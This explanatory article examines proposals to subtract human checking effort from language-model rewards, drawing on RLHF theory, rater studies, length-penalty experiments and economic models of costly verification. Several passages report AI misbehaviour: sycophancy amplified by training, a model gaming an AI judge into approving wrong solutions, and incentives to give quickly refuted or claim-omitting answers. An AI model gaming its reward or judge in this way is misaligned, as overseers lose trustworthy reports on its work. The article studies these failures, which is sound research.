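# Charging AI outputs for the effort needed to check them

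## What does it mean to charge an AI answer for the effort of checking it?

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent, and then adjust it to make its answers useful to the people asking questions. Much of this adjustment relies on people, called raters, who read and score the model's answers. Developers then change the model so that it gives more answers like those that scored well. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

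To score an answer properly, a rater has to check it, which takes time, skill and a number of steps. Checking a claim about a drug, for example, may require reading a trial report that only a pharmacologist can follow. Ordinary scores leave this effort out, so two equally good answers get the same score even when one took four times as long to check. One proposal is to subtract the effort of checking from the score, so that training moves the model towards answers whose support is easy to verify. Support here means anything in an answer that backs its claims, such as quotations, citations, reasoning steps, tests or proofs. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a training run that subtracts measured human checking time from a language model's reward, so the case for the proposal has to draw on evidence about its parts.

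### From ratings to a training signal

Raters mostly compare. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which predicts what a rater would choose and can therefore stand in for raters on the far larger number of answers that training produces. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets out the standard version. The reward model gives every answer a number r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

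P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the reward model means minimising a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the model scores the chosen answer one point ahead, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point behind, the penalty is 1.31. The penalty depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

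The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats this step as a trade-off between gaining reward and staying close to the starting model, where β sets how hard training pushes for reward. In the idealised case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward. With β at 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7.

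From this they prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the trait is positively correlated with the weight e^(βr). When β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance between the trait and the reward. The change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, so a habit the model shows half the time can shift more than one it hardly ever shows. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any trait an answer can have, such as carrying a citation that the rater will not open. If raters favour such answers, even slightly and unintentionally, the reward model will learn the preference and training will amplify it.

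### Support that only looks good

Whether raters favour them depends a good deal on their working conditions. An older press report, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, relays Bloomberg's account of the people who graded Google's chatbot, then called Bard. They sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer, and in some cases the guidelines told them to judge from current knowledge or a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Such a rater can see that an answer has citations but has no time to check whether they support it.

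Votes from ordinary users show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) ran a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better reply. It fitted the same kind of preference formula as above to more than 12,000 votes, with features of the answers added. Answers with more citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and citations to irrelevant pages had one of 0.273. The analysis is correlational and the voters were not paid raters, but training a model on these votes would have rewarded supporting citations only slightly more than irrelevant ones.

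Researchers voting on scientific answers behave differently. *SciArena* (2025), which covers a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found a citation-count coefficient of only 0.039 and a clear preference for citations that matched the claims they were attached to. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, from 102 researchers, holding length, content and variety of sources constant. An answer one standard deviation ahead in number of citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one standard deviation more variety among its sources made it 1.8 points more likely. In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training, answers lost votes when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

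In both sets, the annotators knew their fields and had access to the cited sources, and it is unclear from the data which mattered more. Either way, the worry seems to apply much more to raters who lack the time or knowledge to check than to raters in general.

Using an AI judge instead does not obviously help. The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges could not open the sources, and all four rewarded variety of citations more strongly than the researchers did. One standard deviation more variety made an answer 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win, depending on the judge, compared with 1.8 points when the researchers judged. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a training experiment from 2026, the judge was a language model that answered yes-or-no questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing,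 because the model being trained had found ways to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the judge the true answer on as few as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. The parallel with a hurried person is loose, but an AI judge puts the same kind of pressure on the answers.

Some tasks need no rater because a test suite can run a program or a proof checker can go through a proof, and the result can serve directly as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, notes that this works only where a checker can objectively verify the output. Literature summaries, advice and analysis mostly can't be verified this way, and charging for the effort of checking would matter most for them.

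### Score minus λ times checking cost

In its simplest form the proposal is one line:

reward = score − λ × checking cost

The checking effort is the time, expertise and steps a rater needs to reach a well-founded verdict. λ (lambda) is the number of points deducted from the score for each unit of that effort, and the checking charge is λ times the effort.

Suppose a rater gives 8 points to each of two correct answers to the same question. The first cites three whole papers, and checking whether they support the answer takes 12 minutes. The second quotes the sentences that settle the question and takes 3 minutes to check. If the charge λ is 0.2 points per minute, the first answer loses 2.4 points and ends at 5.6, while the second loses 0.6 and ends at 7.4.

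Without the charge, training would not favor either answer. The charge creates a gap of 1.8 points between them. If these points are on the reward model's own scale and β is 1, Shapira and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds of the quoting answer against the other by e^1.8, or about six. If both answers had taken 12 minutes to check, the charges would have been equal and the gap would have been zero. Training therefore responds to differences in checking effort between possible answers to the same question. When every answer to a question is equally laborious to check, the charge does not favor any of them.

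The second answer takes nine minutes less to check because it quotes its evidence. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, divides the checking of a scientific argument into identifying the main claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, testing whether the evidence supports the claim, judging the methods, and keeping track of the limitations. A quoted sentence removes most of the locating and leaves the rater with the testing. Ma also points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct that structure. Five raters who score the quoting answer save forty-five minutes between them, and later users who check it save nine minutes each.

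Measuring the effort of checking in minutes is a simplification. A minute of a specialist's time costs more than a minute of a lay rater's, and "well-founded" doesn't specify how deep the check should go. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), an economic model of workers who hand tasks to AI, allows the cost of checking to rise as the easy errors run out and the worker has to recompute results or consult an expert. One of its example cost curves is s + s²/2, where s is the verification effort on a scale from 0 to 1, so the second half of the checking costs 40% more than the first.

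λ also fixes how much quality the developer will give up for ease of checking. At 0.2, five minutes are worth one point. A weaker answer that scores 6 and takes one minute to check ends at 5.8, slightly above the correct answer with the three papers. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, and it's easy to see how a high λ could go wrong.

The charge depends on the effort of checking an answer, not on its length. The quoting answer may well be the longer of the two, because it contains the quotations. A two-sentence answer with no source would do very well under a length penalty, but a rater might need 25 minutes of searching to confirm it, and at the same λ its score would end up at 3. Length and checking effort often rise together, but a developer who penalised length would be discouraging the quotations that make an answer quick to check.

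The charge also doesn't reward the rater for reaching the right verdict. If a rater spends three minutes on a false answer and approves it (a false acceptance), the charge is 0.6, the same as if the answer were true. If a rater spends twelve minutes and correctly rejects a bad answer, the charge is still 2.4. Only the score can discourage errors, and only if raters actually check. The formula also assumes that someone knows the checking cost. A developer can easily record the observed effort, which is the time the rater spent, but that can be far lower than the checking cost. In the three minutes that Popular Science describes, a rater could finish checking the quoting answer but get only a quarter of the way through the other.

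### Why checking has become the scarce input

For a long time, the effort of writing filtered out some unreliable work. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, observes that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. That did little harm while good writing took effort. Now anyone can produce long, competent prose on demand, and Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly disregard the writing. Ma similarly argues that producing a plausible paper once took expertise and months of work, which kept out many unreliable papers. AI has removed much of that barrier without making verification correspondingly easier.

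Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the argument into a model with two cost curves. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) In simplified form:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth shows ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of producing an answer but doesn't change the cost of checking it. A mistake may show up in milliseconds if it is a programming error that a compiler catches, or after years if it is a bad venture investment. Experience shortens the wait, because experts can often foresee the outcome, but experts also earn more. One who checks twice as fast at three times the wage makes checking 50% more expensive.

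A firm gains from handing a task to AI when automating it costs less than the human wage. Doing so is safe only if verifying the output also costs no more than verification is worth to the firm. As computing power grows, more tasks meet the first condition but not the second, and the firm has an incentive to use the output unchecked. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and the share that people can affordably verify. They note that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds.

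This is a theoretical model, and its conclusion follows largely from leaving computing power out of the second formula. Its verification cost also covers more than the effort of checking a single answer, since it includes the risk a person carries while waiting for an error to surface. Still, the model helps show where the proposal fits. How long it takes to find out whether an answer is right depends partly on the task, but for many questions it also depends on what the answer gives the person checking it, and training can change that.

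*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the imbalance in a real workplace. He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. Output was measured in pull requests, the packages of changed code that developers submit for colleagues to review before the code goes into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI tools at different times, He and colleagues could use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares each developer's monthly output before and after adoption and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

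Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. For the increase associated with AI use, He and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate of 1.46. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning that a person wrote a comment, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose over the same period from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

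That looks much like the hurried rater, except that these reviewers' verdicts were not training a model. Review also thinned generally, not just for code written with AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review than the others, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

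As review declined, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing caught little, or the automated reviewers caught enough. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, slow-growing defects and code that is hard to maintain, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They studied a single firm with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to adopt, and the review figures describe a trend rather than estimate what AI caused. The records show when reviews took place, but not how long anyone spent reading.

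## How can the cost of checking be written into a reward?

The simplest way to penalize checking effort is to subtract that effort, multiplied by a weight λ, from every score. A developer could also apply the penalty only to correct answers, impose a time limit, adjust λ until the average checking time fits a budget, or compare the checking time with the time the task would take without AI. These designs differ greatly in how they treat wrong answers and hard questions.

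Most of the evidence on how such rewards behave comes from efforts to shorten the output of reasoning models. These models write out long working before they answer, which makes them expensive to run, so researchers have trained them with a penalty on length, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). A computer can count tokens exactly and for free, whereas measurements of a rater's time are noisy and expensive. The length experiments are useful for comparing forms of penalty, but they don't test a penalty on human effort.

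The table compares the two correct answers from the earlier example with two wrong answers to the same question, which the rater gives 2 points for the parts they get right. It shows what each answer earns under a penalty of λ = 0.2 points per minute of checking, under a discount that multiplies the score by 0.97 for every minute of checking, and under a five-minute limit, where an answer earns nothing if the check isn't finished in time.

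| Answer | Score | Minutes to check | Flat charge | Charge on correct answers only | Discount | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, quotes its evidence | 8 | 3 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 8 |
| Correct, cites three whole papers | 8 | 12 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Wrong, with a glaring error | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Wrong, with a buried error | 2 | 12 | −0.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |

### A flat price per minute

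Under a flat charge, which takes λ points per minute off every answer, the glaring error beats the buried one by 2.2 points. Raters might welcome that, since they are more likely to catch a glaring error. The trouble comes on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a serious attempt takes 12 minutes to check and is right with probability p. The alternative is a careless answer that a rater can refute in one minute. The attempt earns 8p + 2(1 − p) − 2.4 on average and the careless answer earns 1.8, so the attempt comes out ahead only if p is above 0.37. More generally, it comes out ahead only if

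p > λ × extra minutes of checking ÷ score gap between right and wrong answers.

Below that point, training favours answers that are quickly refuted.

Penalizing length can make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. One version of the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.3 times the share of the token limit that the answer used. The starting model solved 88.8% of 500 test problems with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 400 training steps, the model trained with this penalty solved 86.8% with 3,279 tokens. After 1,200 steps, it solved 68.0% with 561 tokens. On a set of 30 harder competition problems, it went from solving 30% to solving none. A model trained for correctness alone stayed at 88.8% on the main test, and its answers still became about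 a quarter shorter.

Lee and colleagues trace part of the collapse to the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the difference in reward between them mostly determines the result. If every answer is wrong, the rewards differ only by the charge, and the division magnifies those small differences. For example, two wrong answers with charges of 0.02 and 0.03 have an average charge of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so they end up at +1 and −1, the same values a right and a wrong answer would get. GRPO therefore pushes the model at full strength towards shorter answers even on questions it can't solve.

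If effort were measured in minutes instead of tokens, the same arithmetic would push the model towards the wrong answer that the rater could refute fastest. The experiment covers one small model and one training method, but the break-even formula does not depend on either.

### Charging only correct answers

reward = score − λ × checking cost, if the answer is correct
reward = score, if it is not

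With this condition, the serious attempt earns 5.6 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, while the careless answer always earns 2. The serious attempt is worthwhile however small p is, as long as the charge on a correct answer is less than the 6-point gap between right and wrong answers. At 0.2 points per minute, the charge stays below 6 points for any check shorter than 30 minutes.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, built that guarantee into the formula. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

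1 − α × σ((length − average length) ÷ standard deviation),

where α is at least 0 and below 1, and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. Because σ never exceeds 1, even an extremely long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. With α at 0.5, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one two standard deviations longer earns 0.56.

The average and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same question, so a hard question that needs long working doesn't lead to a higher charge. A checking charge could work the same way, so that twelve minutes would count as quick on a question whose correct answers usually take twenty to check. But the developer would need timed checks of several correct answers to each question, which would take a lot of rater time.

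Arora and Zanette trained two models for only 100 steps. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, used about 50% fewer tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy. On harder problems it used 30% fewer tokens and lost about 1% in accuracy. On a competition set it used 16% fewer and became slightly more accurate.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also reports, from a direct comparison, that restricting the length reward to correct answers improved accuracy and shortened outputs. When the reward applied to wrong answers as well, short wrong answers and long correct ones received similar rewards, and the model had less reason to shorten its correct answers. This unconditional version led to longer outputs, whereas Lee and colleagues' flat charge led to a collapse into very short ones. The two experiments used different formulas, so neither failure is certain to appear in a new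 setting.

The condition isn't a complete safeguard either. Lee and colleagues ran a version that gave only correct answers a brevity bonus, of up to 0.3 points. One run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, while another, differing only in its random starting conditions, fell to 59.6% with 591 tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that the correct answers had become so similar in length that GRPO magnified the remaining differences, much as it did with the all-wrong groups.

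A multiplicative charge has the condition built in if wrong answers score zero. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for correctness by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. If K is instead the number of minutes spent checking, a γ of 0.97 gives the table's two correct answers almost the same rewards as the flat charge does. The two methods differ more when checking takes a long time. An 8-point answer that takes an hour to check ends at −4 under the flat charge and at 1.3 under the discount. In the table, wrong answers get partial credit, which the discount reduces more the longer they take to check, so it still ranks the glaring error above the buried one.

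Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from long integers. Charging for checking effort could likewise encourage a model to leave out claims, since that gives the rater less to check.

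All of these experiments had an answer key, but a literature summary usually counts as correct if the rater approves it, so the condition is only as reliable as the rater's verdict. It protects honest attempts at hard questions, but it also removes the pressure to make errors easy to find. The glaring and buried errors in the table both earn 2 points, although the buried one takes 12 minutes to find and is more likely to be accepted by mistake. Prover-verifier training, which rewards a model for convincing a weaker one, is meant to deal with errors more directly.

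### A time limit for the rater

reward = score, if the rater reaches a verdict within T minutes
reward = 0, otherwise

A time limit caps the effort spent on checking, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it. But it also makes the rule for unfinished checks very important. If raters have to score an answer on whatever impression they have when time runs out, they work under the same conditions as Bard's hurried graders. Counting unfinished checks as failures means an answer passes only if the rater can verify it within the limit.

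The reward doesn't depend on how far the checking time is above or below the limit. With T at five minutes, an answer that takes four minutes to check gets the same reward as one that takes one minute, and an answer that takes six gets nothing. If no answer to a question can be checked in five minutes, every answer scores zero and the question provides no training signal. The same answer may also pass with a specialist and fail with a lay rater.

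Flat stretches can be useful, however. Lee and colleagues argue that thresholds avoid the GRPO collapse because making an answer slightly shorter doesn't change its reward away from the threshold, so GRPO has no small difference to magnify.

A softer version charges for the probability of going over the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for AI agents that have to work within a budget. Each budget b has its own price λ_b, and the penalty is

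sum over budgets of λ_b × (probability of overspending at budget b − δ),

where δ is the share of overspending that the developer tolerates. Applied to raters, this could mean a 20-minute budget for specialists and a 5-minute one for lay raters, each with its own λ. The formula also divides each price by how often its budget comes up in training. If specialists checked only 10% of the answers, each of their overruns would count ten times λ, which would stop the more common lay checks from dominating the penalty.

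### Choosing λ

In all of these designs except the hard time limit, someone has to choose λ or its equivalent. Points of score have no natural exchange rate with minutes, so choosing a number directly is mostly guesswork. A developer does know how much rater time is available, however. Fifty raters who each check answers for six hours a day have 18,000 minutes. If they need to score 3,600 answers, the budget is five minutes per answer. The developer can then state the goal as

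maximise average score, subject to average checking cost ≤ B,

and let training find λ. The reward becomes score − λ × (checking cost − B). After each batch of answers, λ rises if the average cost was above B and falls if it was below, but never goes below zero.

Suppose B is five minutes and λ starts at 0.2, rising by 0.02 for each minute that a batch's average checking time is over B and falling by 0.02 for each minute under. A batch that averages eight minutes raises λ to 0.26, and a later batch that averages four lowers it to 0.24. In the idealised case, the developer can also use the value at which λ settles to estimate how much extra rater time would raise the average score. If λ settles at 0.3, one more minute of average checking time would raise the average score by about 0.3 points.

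Several methods for training language models already use this kind of cap. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes that objective as the average of r − λ(c − d), where r is the reward, c the cost and d the limit. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to the flat charge if λ stays fixed. The objective is then the reward minus λ times the cost, plus a constant that has no effect on training.

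*LACONIC* (2026) caps the average length of answers over all questions, so an olympiad problem can use more tokens than simple arithmetic. A cap on average checking time would similarly let a few hard questions take half an hour to check if easy ones took a minute. *LACONIC* also warns that this kind of linear penalty drives the model towards extremely short answers. Whenever λ is above zero, an answer already under the cap still earns more reward by becoming shorter. A developer could penalize only the minutes above B, but this would be closer to a limit on each answer than to a cap on the average.

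Another approach sets λ by how much accuracy the developer is prepared to lose. Lee and colleagues did this with a controller that started with a small weight on brevity, raised it by 2% at a time while accuracy held, and cut it by 5% when accuracy had fallen by two points or more over a 100-step window. The brevity bonus applied only to correct answers, and the controller measured length against a target that moved with the model's recent correct answers. The final model solved 88.4% of the main test problems, down from 88.8% at the start, and used 62% fewer tokens. Accuracy fell more on the hardest problems, from 78.4% to 74.6%.

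Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial, setting it as far below 1 as they could without reducing training accuracy. They also proved that when γ is close enough to 1, the available model with the highest discounted reward is the most accurate one, and length matters only for breaking ties. How close γ must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose one way of answering is right 90% of the time and takes 12 minutes to check, while another is right 80% of the time and takes 3. Their discounted rewards are 0.9 × γ^12 and 0.8 × γ^3, so the more accurate way earns more only when γ is above about 0.987. At the table's discount of 0.97, the less accurate way earns more.

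In the experiments, a carefully chosen γ shortened answers with little loss of accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school problems became 22% shorter while its accuracy stayed at 91%. Smaller values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy. Each trial value needed its own training run, so tuning γ would be much harder if every run also needed thousands of timed human checks.

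### Comparing with the cost of working without AI

A fixed penalty per minute of checking ignores how much work an answer saves. Twelve minutes of checking is worthwhile if the task would otherwise take the person two hours, but not if they could do it themselves in ten minutes. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is an early, detailed treatment of this problem that studies GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as it worked in August 2022. When a programmer paused, Copilot suggested code in grey text, and the programmer could accept the suggestion or keep typing.

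If Copilot shows nothing, the programmer spends W seconds writing the code. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer spends V seconds verifying it. With probability p they accept it and spend E seconds editing. Otherwise they reject it and spend W′ seconds writing the code themselves. They may also wait τ seconds for the suggestion to appear. The suggestion's utility δ (a different quantity from the tolerated overspending above) is the time it saves:

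δ = W − [V + p × E + (1 − p) × W′] − τ

If a rejected suggestion was no help at all, W′ equals W and the formula simplifies to

δ = p × (W − E) − V − τ.

The suggestion saves time when δ is above zero. As long as editing takes less time than writing, that means

p > (V + τ) ÷ (W − E).

If a programmer needs 6 seconds to verify a suggestion, 30 to write the code without it and 10 to edit an accepted suggestion, with no waiting, then showing the suggestion saves time only when the probability of acceptance is above a threshold of 6 ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.3. At 0.3, showing it takes an average of 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 30 seconds, the same as writing the code. At 0.5, it takes 26 seconds, which saves 4. Halving the verification time lowers the threshold to 0.15, so suggestions that are easier to check can be worth showing even when they are less likely to be accepted.

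The derivation assumes that programmers only accept or reject suggestions, and in the data they browsed alternatives for fewer than 1% of them. It also assumes that a rejected suggestion is useless, and this assumption matters more. If reading a bad suggestion gives the programmer an idea that cuts the writing time from W = 30 seconds to W′ = 25, the general threshold, (V + τ + W′ − W) ÷ (W′ − E), falls to 1/15, or about 0.07.

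Unlike the flat charge, δ as a reward gives no answer a score of zero, so an AI answer that takes more time than it saves scores below zero. It also gives more weight to being right as the task gets longer. Suppose one answer has a 50% chance of acceptance and takes 6 seconds to verify, while another has a 40% chance and takes 3 seconds, and each needs 10 seconds of editing if accepted. When writing takes 30 seconds, the answer that is quicker to verify scores higher, with an expected saving of 5 seconds against 4. When writing takes 300 seconds, the answer that is more likely to be right scores higher, with 139 seconds against 113.

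Mozannar and colleagues wanted to estimate these quantities from Copilot's logs. Over two weeks, 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python were shown 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523. (The paper gives the acceptance rate as 21.4%, but these counts make it 19.9%.) The researchers measured verification time as the gap between the moment a suggestion appeared and the programmer's next recorded action. Their best predictor of that gap explained 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13) and was not much better than always guessing the median. During a long gap, the programmer might have been reading the suggestion carefully, thinking about something else or looking at documentation.

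Mozannar and colleagues therefore gave up on estimating δ and predicted only whether a programmer would accept the suggestion. This predictor did better: given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranked the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Its accuracy was 81.1%, only slightly above the 78.9% reached by a baseline with no ranking ability. In a separate sample of 21 programmers who had labelled what they were doing at each moment, adding those labels raised accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. Acceptance depends partly on the programmer's state, and checking time probably does too, which is a problem for any charge that treats checking time as a property of the answer.

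The predictor can be used to hide suggestions that programmers would probably reject. In a replay of the logs, it could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected, and Copilot would not have needed to generate 12.9% at all. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, of which 91.3% were rejections. The paper estimates that this would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but notes that the figure is probably too high. Its numbers imply about 38%, because the hidden suggestions would include 4.6 of the original 22.5 percentage points of acceptances. The replay can't show whether the filter would help programmers finish their work sooner. GitHub later put a minimal version of it into Copilot.

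Mozannar and colleagues tested what would happen if acceptance were the reward. They trained an acceptance model on suggestions and their contexts, then used it to score every opening portion of the known solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token alone to the full solution. The best choice would usually be the full solution. But when the context already included at least one line of the solution, the top-scoring portion fell within the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40. This bias toward short portions did not appear when the context contained only the problem description.

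The first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole of it, so a system can gain acceptances by offering code in tiny pieces. The experiment ranked ready-made fragments and didn't train a language model, and the bias toward short fragments may partly reflect the short suggestions that Copilot tended to show. Still, the acceptance reward leaves out the typing time a suggestion saves and the time it takes to read, which the full formula includes. Suppose programmers accept a one-token suggestion 90% of the time, it saves half a second of typing, and it takes one second to read. Its utility is 0.9 × 0.5 − 1, or −0.55 seconds. The earlier suggestion, with a 50% chance of acceptance, saves four seconds.

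### When the checker bears the cost

Economists have studied costly checking for decades, but they usually ask when the person who needs the information should pay for a check. In Robert Townsend's 1979 paper *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, an investor can't see how a borrower's project turned out without paying to inspect it. Under the best contract, which resembles ordinary debt, the borrower repays a fixed amount, and the investor pays for an inspection only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay.

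*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, studies how to award a single prize, such as a job that a dean can give to one of several departments. Each department knows how valuable the job would be if it received it, and the dean can pay to check a department's claim. The best rule picks a favoured department and a threshold in advance. If no other department's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favoured department gets the job without a check. Otherwise the dean checks the department whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and gives it the job if the claim is true.

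Both models take the cost of a check as given, and the person who pays it saves money by checking less often. But a language model's answer partly determines how much it costs to check, so it makes sense to charge the answer for that cost. Checking less often is also harder in RLHF than in lending, because a rater who inspects only suspicious answers still has to score the others, and those unchecked scores would influence the reward model.

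*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) applies the economists' side of the problem to language models. It studies a system that generates candidate answers, scores them at low cost, and runs a more costly check, such as hidden tests on code, until one passes. If each candidate's chance of passing is known, the system minimizes cost by checking only candidates whose chance exceeds a threshold.

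For example, suppose generating and scoring a candidate costs 1, a check costs 6, and half the candidates have an 80% chance of passing while the other half have a 10% chance. The threshold is then 0.6, so the system discards the weak candidates unchecked. Finding a correct answer costs 10 on average, compared with about 15.6 if the system checked every candidate.

In practice, these probabilities are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that gradually enlarges the pool of candidates and checks those with the highest scores. If higher-scoring candidates are never less likely to pass, its expected cost is at most 154 times the ideal. This worst-case guarantee is loose, and the method did much better in experiments. On problems with at least one correct candidate, the cheapest fixed policy that also always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as the method on mathematics and 5.5 times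 as much on programming.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, instead choose among cheap but unreliable verifiers. For each answer, their method picks one verifier, which can accept the answer, reject it or pass it to an expensive and reliable check. It learns which verifier to pick by minimising

λ × (verifier's score − true label)² + (1 − λ) × verifier's cost.

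In this formula a higher λ gives more weight to accuracy and less to cost, whereas in a checking charge it gives more weight to cost. Suppose one verifier has a cost of 0.1 and a squared error of 0.25, while another has a cost of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.04. The verifier with the lower score is preferred. At a λ of 0.5 that is the first, with 0.175 against 0.27. At 0.9 it is the second, with 0.086 against 0.235. The method also sends a few randomly chosen accepted and rejected answers to the reliable check, because otherwise it could keep accepting wrong answers undetected.

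Both methods reduce the effort needed to check existing answers, but they give a model no reason to write answers that are easier to check. A developer could combine them with a charge by sending each answer to the adequate check that takes the least effort and charging for that check. A program whose tests a machine can run would carry almost no charge, while the charge for an argument that needs a specialist would cover the specialist's time. The charge would favour answers that can be checked with little effort, which is useful only if those checks are reliable.

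## How can a rater's time, expertise and checking steps be measured?

Before penalizing outputs for the effort needed to check them, a developer has to decide what to count. A rater checking a sourced answer has to find the passage behind each claim, read it, follow the argument from the passage to the claim, and judge whether the claim holds. In the earlier example, a rater checking the answer that cites three whole papers might spend seven minutes finding the passages, three reading them, one following the argument and one judging the claims. For the answer that quotes its evidence, the rater might spend no time finding passages and one minute on each of the other steps.

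Ma notes that some parts of checking take much more effort than others. Reviewers can often form a first view of whether a paper is new or important from its abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. Working out whether its claims hold usually takes much longer.

The difficulty in checking AI answers often starts with their sources. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 researchers think aloud while they used language models of their choice to look for information. Two of the obstacles were answers that didn't make their sources clear and answers that were unfaithful to their sources. When a source isn't named, finding it can become an open-ended search. A misreported source may take seconds to find, but the rater then has to read it closely enough to notice the mismatch.

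### Time, keystrokes and thought

Machine translation researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Professional translators often correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, and their employers want to know how much effort this work, called post-editing, takes. The textbook chapter *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) divides post-editing into understanding the original and the draft, identifying errors, devising fixes and making them. A rater who only scores an answer has to understand it and identify errors, but not fix them.

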